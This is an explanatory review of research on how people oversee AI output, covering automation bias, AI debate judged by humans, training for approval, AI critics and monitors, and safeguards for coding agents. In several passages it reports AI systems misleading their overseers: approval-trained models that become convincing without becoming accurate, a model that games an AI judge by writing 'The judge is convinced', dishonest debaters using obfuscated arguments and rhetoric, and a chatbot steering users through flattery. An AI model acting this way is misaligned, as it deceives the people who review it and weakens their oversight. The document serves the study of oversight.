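A reviewer like this may do best to accept everything. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, and let c be the chance that the AI is right. If she accepts everything, her accuracy is c. Each time she rejects a wrong answer she gains a point, and each time she rejects a right one she loses a point, so overriding the AI improves her score only if

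(share of wrong answers she rejects) / (share of right answers she rejects) > c / (1 − c)

With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, she has to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. The same reviewer can therefore improve on a weak AI and make a strong one's results worse, without having become any more biased. (The rule counts all mistakes as equally costly.)

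### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do better than this policy of accepting everything on subjects they don't know. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned a 2023 language model and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

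People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after questioning the model, significantly worse than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. They had some ability to spot its errors, and were right on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong (38 percent). Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 18 percent of the questions it got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely to match the score from accepting every answer.

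Even this ability may not carry over to better models. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, though it had been wrong when asked directly. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses, used the responses to work out the answer, or both. A model that makes the same mistake consistently would give people fewer clues to the right answer.

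Half the participants also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before questioning it. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, 73 percent of their answers were right, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved.

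The earlier test for anchoring roughly shows the arguments' effect. A verdict from an AI that is right 75 percent of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 3. People who had read both arguments multiplied those odds by 2.9 on average, and the others by 5.0. This suggests that the others gave the model too much weight. However, the conversation may have given them evidence beyond the model's verdict, and they had to guess how accurate the model was. Their final probabilities were also slightly more accurate by a standard scoring rule, probably because they were more confident in a model that was usually right.

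Scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist a tempting answer, did not predict accuracy. If errors got through because people didn't stop to think, those with higher scores should have caught more of them. Scores on a numeracy test did predict accuracy, but only weakly. Thinking style and pay did make some difference in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the puzzles needed no special knowledge.

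Telling half the participants about a £6 bonus had no detectable effect either. This was a poor test of whether pay matters, because the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated a participant's questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions, rather than on whether the participant answered correctly. Nobody earned the bonus.

### Twenty minutes of research

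In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

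The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. When experts looked at the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly worse than the others. The remaining 39, who earned $15 for each right answer and could stop researching once they felt sure, showed no such difference.

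More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including people who earned $15 for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the model's explanation.

That would be a mistake, because most of the claims in a wrong explanation may be true. Suppose a wrong explanation makes five claims, one of them false, while a right explanation makes five true ones. A reviewer starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the answer is right, checks three of the claims and finds them all true. If the answer were wrong, she would have a 40 percent chance of missing the false claim, so her odds should rise to 3/0.4, or 7.5 to 1. But she also has a 60 percent chance of finding the false claim in a wrong explanation and rejecting the answer,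 so over many wrong answers a good reviewer's confidence should fall on average.

If her confidence rises instead, she may be giving the true claims too much weight, which is a bias. Or she may read about the false claim without recognising that it is false, which is a lack of knowledge. The easiest evidence to find online may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to see what people conclude from the same research when they don't know the AI's answer.

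Only ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73 percent of the time on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who saw the answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to tell.

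The fact that people could reach 73 percent alone doesn't imply that they should have beaten 75 percent with the AI's help. Suppose a person and the AI make independent errors on two-choice questions. The person only has to choose when the two disagree, and the AI is then slightly more likely to be right, so the best policy is to accept its answer, which gives 75 percent overall. The person could do better only if they knew on which questions their own research was most reliable.

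### Where did the earlier gains come from?

Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2022. People who questioned a language model did better than the model alone or people alone, on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long passages. This was an early test of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues thought good questioning had contributed to the gains.

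Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who questioned the model for longer did worse. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

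This strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if no one evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows 20 percent of the answers, and the model is right on 60 percent of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68 percent. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, so it is weak evidence of how people will oversee stronger models.

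The reanalysis doesn't show that questioning the model was useless, because people probably asked more about harder questions. It also found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the questions about passages, where people may have gained because their skills differed from the model's and they could combine the two.

A broader review fits the idea that the gains depend on what the person can add. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. This is roughly what the rule for overriding an AI predicts for reviewers whose skill stays the same, so it doesn't show that better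 AI makes people more biased. The losses came mostly from tasks that required a decision, while people creating content tended to gain. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall gain or loss.

### Can people judge a debate between AIs?

Debate is meant to help judges who can't check an answer themselves, because each AI can win by pointing out mistakes in the other's case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people on technical subjects few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some read a debate between two copies of the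 model. Others questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). But the percentages imply that only 92 people read these debates, so 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. Because this group started below 50 percent, part of its improvement could also come from people guessing both times.

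But another group's accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after they read the same kind of debate and before they discussed it with other participants. Carro and colleagues found that, across the two groups, 61.3 percent of judgments after the debate were right, which is better than guessing. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy, unlike in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

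A person who just wanted the right answer would have done better to ask an AI. Five commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges chose the right statement 85 to 93 percent of the time without any debate. Debate is intended for situations where nobody knows whether the AI will answer honestly, and the experiment imitated this by assigning the adviser a side at random. In practice, an AI usually argues for the answer it would give anyway. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method of oversight had beaten an adviser that argues this way. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't change that, because its adviser couldn't choose its side.

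Earlier experiments help explain when debate works. Carro and colleagues report that human judges also benefited in a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, though by less. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when judges in that study had a single human adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can point this out, which may help a judge who lacks information more than advice to think harder would.

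Debaters can also use rhetoric that appeals to judges' known biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used anchoring, jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. The individual estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

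So a bias on the psychologists' list does seem to affect people who judge debates, though the experiment doesn't show which one. The tactics were also stronger than average, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer side also gave an additional reason for its case, and a judge persuaded by that reason was not necessarily showing a bias.

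The experiment may also point to a larger problem, that judges do worse when the side telling the truth speaks second. They were right 41 percent of the time in that case, compared with 63 percent when it spoke first. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

Noticing the tactics might protect judges. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a tactic chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

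### How good does a judge have to be?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it. A judge may recognise a good argument that she could never have thought of, and debate then lets her reach answers beyond her own ability. But if she readily accepts arguments that fit her prejudices, debaters can use those prejudices to lead her further astray. Irving and Askell call the conjecture "only intuition" and add that the threshold could differ widely between questions.

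The formula for training on people's preferences shows how there could be a threshold. Suppose judges prefer the honest argument with probability p, and developers use their verdicts to train the debaters. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds that a debater will argue honestly by

(p / (1 − p))^β

where β again measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a debater starts out honest half the time. If p is 55 percent, the debater will be honest 73 percent of the time when β is 5, and 98 percent when β is 20. If p is 45 percent, those figures become 27 and 2 percent. A small difference in the judges' ability therefore decides whether training makes debaters honest or dishonest.

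In this simple model, the threshold is 50 percent, and it applies to each kind of question separately. Judges who are right 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones would train debaters to be honest about the easy questions and dishonest about the hard ones. The problem would not show in the judges' average accuracy, which would still be good.

The shift that Liu and colleagues measured is large enough to push some judges below the threshold. If judges choose the truth 55 percent of the time in a plain debate, an 8.6-point shift towards the dishonest side would reduce this to about 46 percent. But an honest debater could use the same tactics, and the two effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues never let both sides use them in the same debate, so we don't know whether rhetoric helps liars more or only makes verdicts less reliable.

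Some dishonest arguments could defeat even an unbiased judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recounts experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win with ambiguous language or with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. Suppose a debater makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent can't find the wrong step. The opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about an argument with no mistakes. If the judge has time to check 20 steps at random, she has a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw. Thinking more slowly will hardly help her, because there are too many steps to check.

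Researchers have proposed remedies for both tactics. Cross-examination is meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity, but AISI notes that recent experiments with human debaters haven't used it. Prover-estimator debate, a new form of debate, is meant to address obfuscated arguments. Theorists have worked out when it avoids the problem, but AISI describes it as untested in practice.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests separating two causes of a failed check. It sets one limit on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and another on how often the reviewer performs the check incorrectly. If these limits are 30 and 10 percent, a false claim passes one check at most 40 percent of the time and five independent checks at most about 1 percent of the time (0.4^5). But repeating the check won't help if a bias causes her to make the same mistake every time.

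### What changes when developers train for approval?

Psychologists usually choose the errors they show people, and those errors don't change in response to what people miss. Training an AI on reviewers' approval makes its errors depend on what reviewers miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train AI on human feedback, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies to any work that people can't judge reliably.

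Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 80 percent of the time, and another 5 percent contain a subtle error, which they catch 10 percent of the time. Overall, they catch 45 percent of errors. If training then corrects each type of error at the rate reviewers catch it, obvious errors fall to 1 percent of answers and subtle ones to 4.5 percent. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they now catch only 23 percent of the remaining errors.

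The model has still improved in this example, since the share of answers with an error that reviewers miss falls from 5.5 to about 4.3 percent. Training does more harm if it also produces new errors, as it would when reviewers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain right one. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't show by itself that training has made a model worse. To find out, developers need questions with known answers so they can measure how often the model is right as well as how often reviewers approve.

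Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used this approach in 2024. They trained language models for approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then had people with limited time judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted more of their wrong answers, even though nobody had instructed the models to mislead them.

Later experiments on this kind of training have used AI judges, which are cheaper than people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained without an opponent learned to impersonate others and to add comments such as "The judge is convinced". When the judge was weakened, adding a critic helped it keep telling right answers from wrong ones, and letting the first model reply to the critic helped more. With a stronger judge, the reply made no difference. These results fit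 the idea that debate can make up for some weakness in the judge, but human judges probably wouldn't fall for the same tricks.

How these tricks arose matters more for human reviewers than the tricks themselves. Nobody had to know beforehand that a judge would respond to "The judge is convinced", because training rewards whatever gets approval. That could be anchoring, flattery or exploiting a weakness that no psychologist has tested. Developers can use the catalogue of biases to decide where to start looking, but a model that exploits none of the biases in it could still have learned to exploit others.

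AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect because people rarely make them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that AI can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs a test for whether another model is secretly scheming, then saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the other model can see the name. If De Neys is right that people stop to think when something feels off, and if they learned that feeling from human mistakes, they may not stop for a mistake like this. An experienced reviewer could then lose much of her advantage, even though she would see the problem at once if someone pointed it out.

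Even then, reviewers would be unable to see other errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some future AI research will depend on concepts or reasoning that people can't follow at all. They support this with arguments rather than experiments, and acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch.

### What does the AI Security Institute treat as unknown?

AISI's agenda starts with a model trained on ratings from people who know less than it does. It assumes that the model's answers really are good or bad, even if nobody can tell at the time. The agenda lists many reasons why raters may be wrong in a consistent direction, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. It leaves open how to train a good model despite these errors.

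Some of AISI's narrower questions now have partial answers. One is whether raters do better if they discuss a case first. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussion after a debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Another is whether people can tell if a strong model is right by questioning it, and which questions work best. The first study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that they can to some extent, but the questions that worked often depended on the model contradicting itself.

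AISI also doesn't know whether giving raters more time would help overall, since they would then produce fewer ratings. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 20 minutes of research made people surer of both wrong and right answers, which is another reason to doubt that more time would help. AISI doesn't know whether raters would ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it too closely.

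Another open question is whether non-experts could learn to recognise a trustworthy AI answer from its surface. People can sometimes do this with human experts, from how confidently or crisply the expert speaks. Researchers might find a similar signal in an AI's answers or inside the model. But as with citations, training on raters' judgments could teach a model to produce the signal even when its answer is wrong, so researchers would have to test the signal again after training, on questions whose answers they know.

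## Which changes to the review process reduce errors, and at what cost?

Twenty minutes of research made reviewers more confident in both wrong and right answers, so more time alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Designers can also change what reviewers see, when they see it and how many decisions they have to make. Most of these changes have drawbacks. Reviewers who reject more wrong answers tend to reject more right ones too, and some designs slow people down or annoy them.

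### Making people think before they accept

One remedy for reviewers who seldom check an AI's answers is cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes them think before accepting an answer. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who are about to act on a first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The ordinary designs showed people its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. None of the three forcing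 designs did significantly better than the others.

| Design | Right ingredient, all questions | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right (implied by the other figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. This supports the two-system account, since people evidently had knowledge they weren't using. But even with forcing, they did much worse than people without AI, so most of the AI's misleading influence remained.

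Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, because people also rejected more of the AI's right suggestions. If forcing adds G percentage points when the AI is wrong and costs L points when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only if

(1 − c) × G > c × L

where c is the chance that the AI is right. Here G is 19 and L is about 5, so forcing helps only if the AI is right less than about 79 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same effects would lower accuracy by about 4 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a strong AI if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

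People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it often were not significantly lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking liked forcing less than the ordinary designs, though Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the benefit went mostly to them. The difference in benefit looks small for the first half of the task, finding the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found it by 21 percentage points among people who enjoy thinking and by 17 among the rest. The gap was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement, with gains of about 9 and 3 points.

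Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but set it to be right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second set, 50 percent of the third and none of the last. In the last set, participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw it first. This gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that answering first helped.

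Participants reached a diagnosis before seeing the verdict, and these diagnoses stayed about as accurate throughout, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a failure to think explains this failure. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the machine. That is a reasonable response for someone who believes the AI is 96 percent accurate. Only six of the 48 participants later mentioned, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. Participants may have needed up-to-date information about the AI's accuracy more than another reason to think about the case.

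*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

A forcing function can also be a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants took a short quiz on the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if an important step changed, and others did both or neither. People who took the quiz accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question.

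When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who took the quiz were less accurate than those who got no question, although the quiz did not noticeably increase mental effort. People rated the combination of quiz and what-if question as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce errors. Designers would therefore need to count missed errors, rather than rely on users' opinions, to find out whether such a question works.

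### Explanations, facts and verdicts

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even though an explanation should help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer. People may have judged whether the explanation sounded reasonable instead of whether the answer was right, which would be an example of attribute substitution. They may also have taken the explanation as a sign that the system was competent, which is reasonable when good explanations are hard to produce.

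In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to check unaided and the explanation made checking easy, which favours the resource-rational account.

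The earlier rule for when to check shows why these two results are compatible. In the first example, a five-minute check saved only 4.8 minutes on average, so it wasn't quite worth doing. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes it clearly worthwhile. But if the explanation is also so persuasive that the reviewer catches only 30 percent of errors instead of 80, the check saves just 1.8 minutes. A designer therefore has to measure both how long checking takes with the explanation and how many errors reviewers catch to know whether the explanation helps.

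Changing how an AI words its advice can also reduce errors. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case and left the decision to them, their decisions stayed unbiased. The change in wording seems to have worked where forcing failed in a similar setting, and it added no extra step. However, people may also benefit less from good advice when it comes as a flag.

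### AI critics and assistants

An AI critic looks for problems in another AI's output and shows them to the reviewer. Unlike a reminder to think, it can help with errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge or time to find. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people working with a critic found about as many bugs in code as the critic alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so the people helped mainly by rejecting the critic's false alarms.

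Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in work they began publishing in 2024, gave an AI assistant to people who check facts in AI answers. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, their reliance was closer to what its accuracy justified. The verdict gives people another answer to anchor on, while a relevant passage from a source makes checking easier.

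*AI Watchdog* tested a critic that monitors a conversation as it happens and warns the user when it detects a manipulative tactic. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand to steer their choices. People who only received the warnings followed 53.7 percent of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent for people who got no warnings. People who also had to write a reply to each warning did not differ detectably from those who got no warnings. Briefing people beforehand had no clear effect on their choices either.

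This is evidence that more deliberation does not always help. *AI Watchdog* suggests that writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but the experiment did not measure attention. Each group had only 30 people. The main figure covers only steered recommendations, so it can't show whether warned people became warier of good advice too.

A critic such as this monitor also needs oversight. The monitor agreed with the researchers' labels 92 percent of the time when they selected it, but only about 80 percent during the experiment. People who were warned made different choices but did not report being more aware of manipulation, so a dishonest monitor could steer users without their noticing. A monitor also has to read every message, so it could expose private conversations unless it runs on the user's own device.

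### Fewer requests, and some planted errors

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. One remedy is to send them fewer harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent act freely within set limits, having software check whatever needs no human judgment, and asking people only about actions with serious consequences. Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real requests and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security already uses a version of this, in which software adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray scans.

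Signal detection theory predicts how much these changes could help. In the earlier example, a reviewer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible caught only one of the 10 harmful requests among 1,000. Suppose an automated check sends her 89 percent of the harmful requests, the share that Anthropic's check blocked, and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Harmful requests would be much more common among those she reviews, so she should refuse more readily. Adding 20 planted requests, and counting each one she misses as a mistake, should lower her threshold for refusing further.

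| What she reviews | Requests she reads | Real harmful requests caught, out of 10 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only those the check passes on | 108 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Those, plus 20 planted harmful requests | 128 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

These figures are probably optimistic. The harmless requests that reach her are the ones that look suspicious, so she may find them harder to tell from harmful ones. About one harmful request in ten never reaches her. If the software blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about nine of the ten harmful requests but also 99 harmless ones, so her main contribution is to let harmless work continue.

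Planted errors also measure how well someone is reviewing, which approval rates can't do. But it takes time to measure one reviewer accurately. If she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 51 to 91 percent. An employer would do better to pool results across a team, or to wait for several weeks of data before drawing conclusions about one person.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use this monitoring to judge staff, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of their reviewing. For example, a reviewer could learn to recognise planted errors and still miss real ones. The software also has to stop a planted command from running when someone approves it.

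A simpler proposal is to limit workload through measures such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that share long or risky jobs among several people. Giving half of Anthropic's testers a break after 50 prompts could also help explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If they were tired, the break should bring the rate back up. If they had learned that prompts were nearly always harmless, the break should do little, but planted errors should help.

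Asking for fewer approvals requires someone to decide in advance which actions are serious, and several minor ones may add up to a serious one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. The reviewer can see how the changes fit together, and may notice a missing step that would never have triggered an approval request. But she reviews the work after it is done, so she would discover a leaked password too late to prevent the leak.

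### Decision hygiene

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a set of habits they call decision hygiene. They compare it to handwashing, which prevents infections without anyone knowing which ones. Under this approach, people divide a judgment into parts, assess each part separately on its own evidence, and leave the overall judgment until the end. If several people are judging the same case, they record their views before discussing it.

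These habits mainly reduce scatter, but dividing a judgment into parts could also reduce attribute substitution. A rater reading an answer about a tax rule might check first whether the rule exists, then whether it applies to this taxpayer, then whether the arithmetic is right. She would score the writing separately, so that she could record that an answer is well written without calling it correct.

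Kahneman had tried something similar in the Israeli army. He designed an interview for recruits in which interviewers asked factual questions, scored six traits one at a time, and only then gave an overall impression. Earlier interviews had been nearly worthless for predicting soldiers' performance, but the sum of the six scores predicted it moderately well. The final impression did about as well as the sum, apparently because interviewers had postponed their intuitive judgment until after scoring the traits.

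Separate scores may not be enough for AI answers. The evaluators described in *Plausibility as Failure* also had separate criteria, but merged them into a few overall impressions. A form could make merging harder by requiring different evidence for each score, such as the text of the tax rule for one and a recalculated figure for another. Each rating would then take longer, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer ratings.

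### Does knowing about automation bias help?

European law relies partly on overseers' awareness of their own biases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop the system. As Vicente and Matute note, overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The loan officer's risk score would count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

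The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The evidence that awareness protects people is mixed. In two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, some warnings about AI errors reduced over-reliance. But in the third, people who read a warning made errors on 32 percent of the images where the AI was wrong, compared with 35 percent for people who used the AI without a warning and 4 percent for people who worked without the AI. As in the first experiment, most people who used the AI knew that it made mistakes, but they often followed it anyway.

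The warning helped more after the AI was removed. When everyone classified similar images alone, people who had used the AI without a warning made the AI's characteristic error 24 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who had read the warning and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. So a warning may help people avoid learning an AI's mistakes even if it does little to stop them from accepting those mistakes while they are using it.

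Longer training doesn't fully prevent errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9 percent, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If it all came from the three flawed cases, scores on those were about 28 points lower. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether physicians without the course would have done worse.

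### How much of this is untested?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support people who oversee agents. They mark only two as their own inventions, and many of the others come from fields such as aviation. Their paper reports no new trials. The table covers the main methods.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Evidence with people reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Anchoring | Mixed: Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit when the AI was wrong, Schlicker and colleagues did not |
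| Choosing when to see the AI's output | Anchoring and loss of skill | Helped when the AI was wrong, about as much as other forcing designs |
| Questions before risky approvals | Careless approval | Ghosh and colleagues found no significant gain over asking nothing |
| Automated checks before human review | Missing rare harmful actions | Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did |
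| Planted errors, breaks, rotation and shifts | Fatigue and missing rare errors | Borrowed from other fields; no trial with agents reported |
| Tracking review times and refusals | Fading attention | Borrowed from other fields; no trial with agents reported |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence as stakes rise | Fading attention | New and untested |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | Agents that adapt to weak oversight | New and untested |
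| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | No trial with agents reported |
| Choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Bad incentives | No trial with agents reported |

The last proposal is awkward for coding agents, because the programmer who approves an action is usually the person who wants the work finished. An employer could have a colleague review risky actions instead, but the colleague may know less about the project.

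### A review procedure for a coding agent

Suppose the programmer from the earlier examples asks an agent to tidy up a project. His employer could combine the better-supported designs as follows.

1. **The agent works on a copy of the project.** It needs no approval for changes that the programmer can undo, and he reviews those together at the end. This saves his attention for actions that could do lasting harm, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

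2. **Software checks every command before it runs.** It pauses the agent before anything irreversible, such as deleting files outside the copy or sending data elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check did this much better than people.

3. **Each request shows facts instead of a verdict.** The programmer sees which files the command would delete, when someone last changed them and whether a backup exists. He doesn't see the agent's description of them as temporary. People made better decisions with flags than with recommendations from a biased AI, and relied more appropriately on an assistant that showed evidence alone.

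4. **For irreversible commands, he first says what he expects to happen.** He might select the folders he expects to lose, and the screen then highlights any others. Answering first helped people judging meals but not physicians, who seem to have doubted themselves when the AI disagreed. A list of unexpected files gives him something definite to investigate instead of a second opinion to defer to.

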